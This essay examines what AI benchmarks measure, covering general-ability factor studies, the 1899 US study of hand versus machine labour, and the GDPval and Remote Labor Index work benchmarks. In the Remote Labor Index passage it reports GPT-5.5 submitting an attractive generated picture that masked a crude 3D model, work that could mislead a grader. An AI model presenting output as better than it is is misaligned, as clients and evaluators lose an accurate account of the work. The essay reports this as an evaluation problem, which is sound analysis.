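The four benchmarks of paid work did not turn out to be a separate kind of test. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the work benchmarks. In the three-factor solution after date adjustment, the work benchmarks loaded mainly on one factor, but so did AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of two of the work benchmarks, so it would be premature to call this factor "ability to do jobs".

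The test was also easier than predicting scores on an unfamiliar kind of work. When Zhu held out one work benchmark, the predictors still included the other three and a second set of command-line tasks from the same family as one of the targets. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out the whole group at once would have been a harder test.

### The concept or the format

Scores on different tests may correlate because the tests require the same ability or because they use the same answer format. A person who is good at eliminating wrong options will do better on multiple-choice exams in both history and physics. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both effects by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and excluded eight because of saturation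 or formatting problems.

Models' rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed about as well across the two groups as within each group. If the labels identified separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks would rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Summarisation was the only labelled capability with distinct rankings.

Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they held back a fifth of the answers and predicted which ones were correct, either from one ability score per model or from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores for a reasoning test and a knowledge test improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average. The improvement was 0.016 for two reasoning tests, so a reasoning test differed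 no more from a knowledge test than from another reasoning test.

The method can detect a distinction when there is one. Some safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and using a separate score for each kind improved the predictions by 0.062.

Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that another model grades. Sharing a format was about twice as strong a predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models as sharing a concept was, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they used only two format categories, benchmarks graded by a model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept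 no longer predicted greater similarity.

The effect of format is hard to separate from that of subject matter, because many of the model-graded tests were refusal tests. Reasoning and comprehension tests could rank models similarly because both concern capability, whatever their format. But one case suggests that format matters, since a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests with graded free answers.

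Bias benchmarks provide a second example. Model rankings for racial bias and gender bias on the same benchmark agreed better than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. In one question from BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, a man and a woman go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong, though the text doesn't specify. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Three years earlier, Burnell and colleagues had also found this link using factor analysis, with BBQ loading almost entirely on their reasoning factor.

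Desai and colleagues caution that they did not control for models' overall ability before comparing the labels. If newer models are better at both reasoning and recalling facts, the two kinds of test will rank models similarly even if the abilities are separate. The tests were also hard to tell apart within each of two groups, models released before October 2024 and models released after, but each group still covered models of very different sizes. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust benchmark labels, but it does not show that reasoning and knowledge are one ability.

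### One ability, or many that improve together

A model from 2026 was usually trained with more data, more computation and better methods than a model from 2024. Developers apply these improvements to many skills at once, so scores would rise together even if the skills had nothing else in common. Zhu acknowledges that this explanation fits positive correlations between scores as well as a single general ability does.

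A rough calculation shows how much release date could contribute to the correlation in Zhu's data. Suppose release date explains half of the variation in every benchmark, as it does for the leading factor. Two benchmarks with no other connection would then correlate at 0.5. The average correlation was 0.79, so among models released at the same time it would be about (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.58. If scores follow a normal distribution, a model that beats another on one test would also beat it on a second about 79% of the time across the whole sample, but about 70% of the time when the two models were released at the same time.

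A narrow test is therefore fairly good for comparing generations of models and mediocre for comparing current competing models. A general ability could explain the remaining correlation of 0.58, but so could Thomson's overlapping elements, a common answer format, or differences in developers' money and skill.

Changes to training offer better evidence than correlations, because Spearman's and Thomson's models predict different effects from such changes. Burnell and colleagues' data include GPT-3 models and similarly sized versions that OpenAI also trained to follow instructions. The average model scores about 0 on each of the three factors. For language modelling, the smallest GPT-3 scored −0.51 and its instruction-trained counterpart scored −4.00, but the two models' reasoning scores were nearly the same, as were their comprehension scores. At the largest size, GPT-3 scored −0.02 for reasoning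 and the latest instruction-trained version scored 3.58, while the latter's comprehension and language modelling scores were only slightly higher than GPT-3's. OpenAI may have changed other things between these versions, but a single ability could not easily produce such uneven differences.

The size of the general factor also depends on which models are sampled, not only on the models' abilities. These studies mostly cover general-purpose language models and rarely include specialised ones, such as Cognizant's small puzzle-solving model, which is good at ARC-AGI-1 and little else. If researchers added a few hundred specialised models to the sample, the correlations between benchmark scores would fall and the general factor would shrink.

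Many partly separate skills that developers improve together seem to explain this evidence better than one underlying ability does. An index can still be useful if so, as Zhu's 77% shows, but it works because of how companies currently train their models. A company that concentrated on one kind of task could raise its score on those tasks without raising its other scores.

### Tasks outside the battery

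The tests in these studies are more alike than the tasks people might want AI to do. All of Kearns's tests are multiple-choice. Desai and colleagues left out tasks that take more than one exchange or need human graders. Zhu dropped the only candidate test that used images, because too few models had scores on it and keeping it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66. These decisions were reasonable, but they removed the kinds of task most likely to weaken a general factor.

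Thomson's model shows how misleading the remaining tests could be. In the earlier example, tests that each drew on 600 of the same 1,000 elements correlated at 0.6. A new task, such as controlling a robot's grip, might also use 600 elements but draw only 100 of them from that pool. It would then share about 60 elements with each test and correlate with each at about 0.1. Adding more tests from the old pool would make the estimate of the general factor more precise without revealing this low correlation.

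Safety benchmarks are a real example of widening the set of tests. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with rankings on capability benchmarks, but that rankings on ethics benchmarks agreed better with capability rankings than with each other. A factor found in one group of tests can therefore extend to some new tasks and fail or reverse on others, and the subject of a task does not reliably predict which.

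Researchers can check a new task directly by testing a range of existing models on it. Zhu proposes adjusting all scores for release date, testing whether the new benchmark forms its own factor, and then predicting its scores from the other benchmarks. If it forms no separate factor and a plain average predicts its scores as well as several factors do, it probably adds little to the existing set. For a task unlike any in the set, researchers also need to compare scores with an outside measure of success.

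Even a perfect correlation between scores on a benchmark and a new task would not show how well models perform the new task. Suppose that five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% on a task that involves using a computer screen. The correlation is 1, but the best model still fails the screen task 91% of the time. METR found a similar gap in models' time horizons, which were much shorter for visual computer use than for software.

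## Samples of paid work, from the 1899 labour study to GDPval

Most of the measures so far began with tasks or prices that were easy to collect. Another way to measure how well machines do people's work is to take a sample of that work. The US government tried this in the 1890s to find out how much labour machinery saved. AI researchers returned to the idea in 2025 with two benchmarks of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

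### Matching hand work to machine work

In 1894 Congress directed the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate "the relative productive power of hand and machine labor". Congress wanted the work done quickly because the men who knew the old methods were dying. Wright's staff spent five years on the study and published almost 1,600 pages on 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods.

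*“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) describes how the agents worked. For each narrowly defined product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced calf shoes, they looked for a factory that made it by modern methods and a workshop that made it by hand. They usually collected two reports on each method, from places far apart, and published the more complete one. According to *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), the agents found hand production from the 1890s for only a quarter of the products. For the rest they searched for older records, one of which dated from 1813.

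For every product, the agents listed each operation in order, with its tools, source of power, workers and time. They scaled the times to a standard quantity. One factory made garden rakes in batches of 300, so they divided its times by 25 to get the time for a dozen. The hand shoemaker had made one pair of shoes and the factory 1,500 pairs, and the agents scaled both to 100 pairs. Scaling up the hand time assumes that a shoemaker with an order for 100 pairs would have worked the same way as for one.

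The agents also numbered the factory's operations and, next to each hand operation, wrote the number of the factory operation that did the same work. Some operations matched one to one. In other cases, a factory split one hand operation into several or merged several into one. The shoes took 72 operations by hand and 173 in the factory.

Wright wanted an overall average but wrote that "no aggregation can be made" from such complicated data. In the early 1970s, the economic historians Stanley Engerman and Robert Fogel listed the study as a key source but considered it far too complex to digitise. Hardly anyone analysed it until Atack, Margo and Rhode did so with modern computers.

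### How much of the saving came from machines

On average, making a product by machine took 14% as much labour time as making it by hand. Atack and colleagues also compared 4,405 matched operations, which took 17.2% as long by machine as by hand. Labour time fell most, by more than 93%, where a factory had merged several hand operations into one.

Factories used steam or water power in only 55% of the matched operations. To estimate how much of the saving came from power, Atack and colleagues compared powered and unpowered operations within the same product. They worked in natural logarithms, in which the average saving was 1.761. A powered operation saved 1.037 more than an unpowered one, which means that it took about 65% less time. Power's share of the average saving was therefore

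(0.552 × 1.037) / 1.761 = 32.5%

This could be too high, because factory owners presumably mechanised the operations where they expected to save the most time. To correct for that, a historian of technology who had not consulted the study sorted the verbs in its descriptions by whether machines of the period could do the work. "Cutting" and "sewing" were classed as work machines could do, unlike "marking" and "overseeing". When Atack and colleagues used only the differences in power that this sorting predicted, power's share fell to 23.5%. The new estimate is imprecise, and the true share could still be a third.

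The division of labour accounted for about another 16%, though Atack and colleagues do not claim this figure is causal. Wright had expected the unpowered operations to be mostly "simple and unimportant". Anyone who looked only at the total times would have credited powered machinery with savings that came largely from other differences between workshops and factories.

### What the choice of products does to the result

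The products covered nearly every branch of manufacturing but were not a representative sample. The study included only products that had been made both by hand and by machine, so it left out anything that only a craftsman or only a factory could make. The agents also looked for factory goods that were no worse than the handmade ones, which probably excluded products that machines made quickly and badly.

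The investigators for the 1899 study also deliberately chose the most modern factories. Atack and colleagues estimate that output per worker in US manufacturing grew by about 1.5% a year over the nineteenth century, which compounds to a factor of about 4.4. The study's matched operations show a factor of 5.8. The study is therefore good evidence that machine methods were much faster for nearly all these products, but weaker evidence of how much labour they saved in an average factory. Atack and colleagues see no reason to think that the share of the saving due to power is also wrong. That seems plausible, but confirming it would require data on ordinary factories, which the study lacks.

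A list of hand operations would also have been a poor guide to the work in a factory. Only about 4% of hand operations vanished, but a third of factory operations were new, and these took up about 16% of working time. Workers now had to tend steam engines, supervise other workers and inspect the finished goods. Some work moved to suppliers. The shoemaker spent 54 minutes carving a pair of wooden forms for each customer's feet, while the factory bought standard forms. The agents sometimes traced the labour in the goods a factory bought, but where they did not, the factory looked more efficient than it was.

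### How GDPval samples office work

A sample of today's jobs could also miss work that AI creates, such as checking its output. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *GDPval* for a more immediate purpose, to test whether models could produce what professionals are paid to produce now.

GDPval starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes up to five mostly digital occupations, choosing those with the highest total wages. An occupation counts as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. GPT-4o classified the tasks, which came from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

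Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of these tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation from a customer's request and a spreadsheet. Other professionals reviewed each task, five times on average. The tasks take people about seven hours on average.

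For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. They could sometimes identify the model's work anyway, for example when Grok mentioned its own name. A comparison took more than an hour. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, partly because they judged style and layout as well as accuracy.

When GDPval was released in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the top score was 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so that score probably understates what models could do by the end of the year.

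A score of 100% on this scale is well above human level. A model that was as good as the professionals and tied 14% of the time would win half of the remaining 86% and score 57%. By the experts' judgement, GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore better than the professionals on these tasks, but its score of 74% does not mean it could do 74% of the work in the 44 occupations.

### When a good result saves time

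Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first and redoing the task whenever the result was unsatisfactory. If w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

The average task took a person 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and its success rate, w, was 0.39. If a professional reviews every output and redoes the failures, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5. If reviewing and failures were ignored, GPT-5 would look 90 times as fast as a person.

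By the same formula, a model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks before it saves any time. GPT-4o succeeded on only 12.5%, so using it would have made the work slower. The calculation underestimates the benefit of using a model in one respect, because people can often repair a poor draft instead of starting again. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. However, the calculation also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. The experts rated about 3% of the losing results as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.

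### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sampled freelance work instead. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this benchmark from 240 projects, most of which freelancers on Upwork had already completed. The freelancers sold the client's instructions, the input files and their finished work for an average of $41 per project. The original projects had cost an average of $633 and taken an average of 29 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

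In one project, a client wants five short animations of a new set of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. In another, the client wants furniture layouts and designs for a bathroom, based on a scanned floor plan and photographs. A model gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which most of the evaluators say yes.

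When the benchmark was released in October 2025, Manus, a commercial AI agent, had the highest automation rate at 2.5%, or six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, so the automation rate could hardly rank these systems. To rank them, evaluators also compared pairs of AI results and chose the one closer to an acceptable project. Many failures were crude. Some systems delivered corrupted files, and one video was eight seconds long when the client had asked for eight minutes.

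Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the evaluations were reliable. They reviewed every result that evaluators had accepted, and in a random sample of 50 projects they found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

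By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Anthropic has released newer versions of Fable since then. The test setup had also improved. When the benchmark was released, sessions had a default limit of one hour, but the newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. The trend therefore measures improvement in the whole system, which is useful to a client, but overstates the models' share of it.

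The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate matched the human rate for four earlier systems, then tested it on two new models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project that could mislead a judge, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, but an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice.

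### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Mostly completed freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

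GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest reasoning setting but completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, so the gap between the two benchmarks is not due to a difference in models. The scoring rules can't explain most of the gap either, because both benchmarks compare AI work with a professional's and count ties in the AI's favour.

The length of the projects does not seem to explain the difference in scores. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but in the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human time rose. Models failed at some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as writing down the notes of a recording, yet finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. METR's time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder, so it does not work for these projects. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, has tasks in banking,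 consulting and law that take only about two hours. Its top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's, although its makers had revised the tasks to be hard for models.

The type of output explains more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual or audio work, which models were poor at checking. They also lacked some of the usual tools. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop does not run on the Linux computers the agents used.

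The choice of projects made the contrast larger. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which therefore "would not provide much information". This is sensible for a benchmark meant to stay difficult, but it makes the automation rate too low as an estimate for freelance work in general. If writing made up a fifth of all projects and models could do half of it, the overall rate would be 12%, even with a rate of only 2.5% on everything else. The results support the claim that AI could complete few of these projects, but not the conclusion that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond it.

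GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, whatever its wages or number of workers, so the overall score isn't weighted by GDP despite the name. The professionals also chose which tasks to write. The graded tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 tasks O\*NET lists, although they cover most of its broader work activities. Neither GDPval nor the previous benchmark is a random sample, so neither supports the kind of estimate a company could make from 1,000 randomly chosen customer emails.

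### What both samples leave out

Both benchmarks cover only work done on a computer. An occupation could qualify for GDPval with up to 40% of its tasks done away from a computer, but the benchmark excludes those tasks. A model's score on a nurse's paperwork therefore does not measure its ability to look after patients.

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval give the model complete written instructions and grade a single delivery. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management because they require contact with clients or colleagues, and search engine marketing because the results take time to appear. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or communication between people.

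Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Brand and Burnham think complete instructions are more realistic for freelance projects, since a freelancer also starts with little knowledge of the client's business. An employee normally knows a great deal that nobody writes down.

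### From realistic tasks to results at work

Psychologists say that a test has *content validity* when its tasks represent the work it is supposed to cover. Experts rated GDPval's tasks about 4.4 out of 5 on average for representativeness, which is some evidence of content validity. Predictive validity is a separate property, which a test has when its scores predict results outside the test. Suppose that a firm takes a random sample of its own reports and a model matches the staff on 80% of them. The sample is representative, but the firm may still save no time if checking a report takes as long as writing one, or if the slow part was finding out what the client wanted.

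GDPval's estimates of time saved come from a formula, not from watching people work. A direct test would give randomly chosen workers in many occupations access to a model and check whether the occupations with high GDPval scores saved the most time. The trials with programmers showed that even realistic tasks can give a misleading idea of how much time a model saves.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) came closer to a real workplace by testing models on the regular work of their own organisation, Epoch AI. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points in the marking scheme. A model could earn 65% on every task without completing any of them to the standard Epoch needs. The tasks are more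 realistic than GDPval's but less representative, since few people work at a small AI research organisation.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few kinds of work or gradually on many. They derived more than 6,000 short text tasks from O\*NET, had experienced workers make over 60,000 judgements of AI results, and found mostly gradual, broad improvement. If that is right, even a fairly narrow sample of office work could track the trend in other office work. But they included only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the finding doesn't extend to work like the animations and floor plans in the Remote Labor Index.

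### Matching abilities to the demands of a job

No benchmark can include every job, so some researchers want to describe what each task requires and compare that with what a model can do. The main attempt is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the first version of ADeLe, which covers 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Each question has a rating on 18 scales of cognitive and knowledge demands, from 0 (negligible) to above 5 (extreme).

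Researchers run a model on the questions and see how its success changes as each demand rises. They can then use a new question's ratings to predict whether the model will succeed on it. Suppose a model usually handles knowledge demands up to level 4, but handles reasoning about what other people believe only up to level 2. It should manage a task that needs level 3 knowledge and level 1 reasoning about beliefs. If the task needs level 4 reasoning about beliefs, the model will probably fail, however much it knows.

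In ordinary testing, a question's difficulty is measured by the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so the same question can be hard for one group and easy for another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that ADeLe instead uses written criteria for each level, so that its ratings do not depend on who takes the test.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies this approach to jobs. Employers ask human applicants about expertise and experience because they can usually assume that applicants share basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate. An AI system may have the expertise but lack one of these basic abilities, and it will then fail in ways nobody expected because the job description didn't include that ability. This is a good reason to look at separate abilities as well as an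 overall score. GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture suggests the kind of weakness such a profile should reveal.

The same paper raises a possible circularity, because a language model rates the demands of questions that researchers then use to test language models. The rating model might overlook demands that language models in general handle badly. A model can also score high because it is familiar with similar questions, and its profile would then show an ability it can't use in a new situation. ADeLe's questions are all text, so it is a poor basis for judging video editing or architecture.

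The use of 18 scales also needs justification. Several factors predicted scores on work benchmarks only slightly better than a plain average did, so a profile should predict better than that average before an employer relies on it. The most useful test would be to rate the demands of many real jobs, predict where a model will fail, and observe it at work. Predicting answers to more benchmark questions is easier because those questions already come with complete instructions.

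The 1899 study allows a rough comparison with an older technology. The historian who sorted its verbs was also judging whether a machine could do the work, but from the verbs alone. Figures from Atack and colleagues imply that factories used power in about 61% of the operations whose verbs the historian considered suitable for machines, and in about 28% of the others. The verbs helped predict where factories used power but left much of the pattern unexplained. A fuller description of each operation might have predicted more. Owners also had to decide whether a machine was worth its cost, which a list of the work's demands does not cover.
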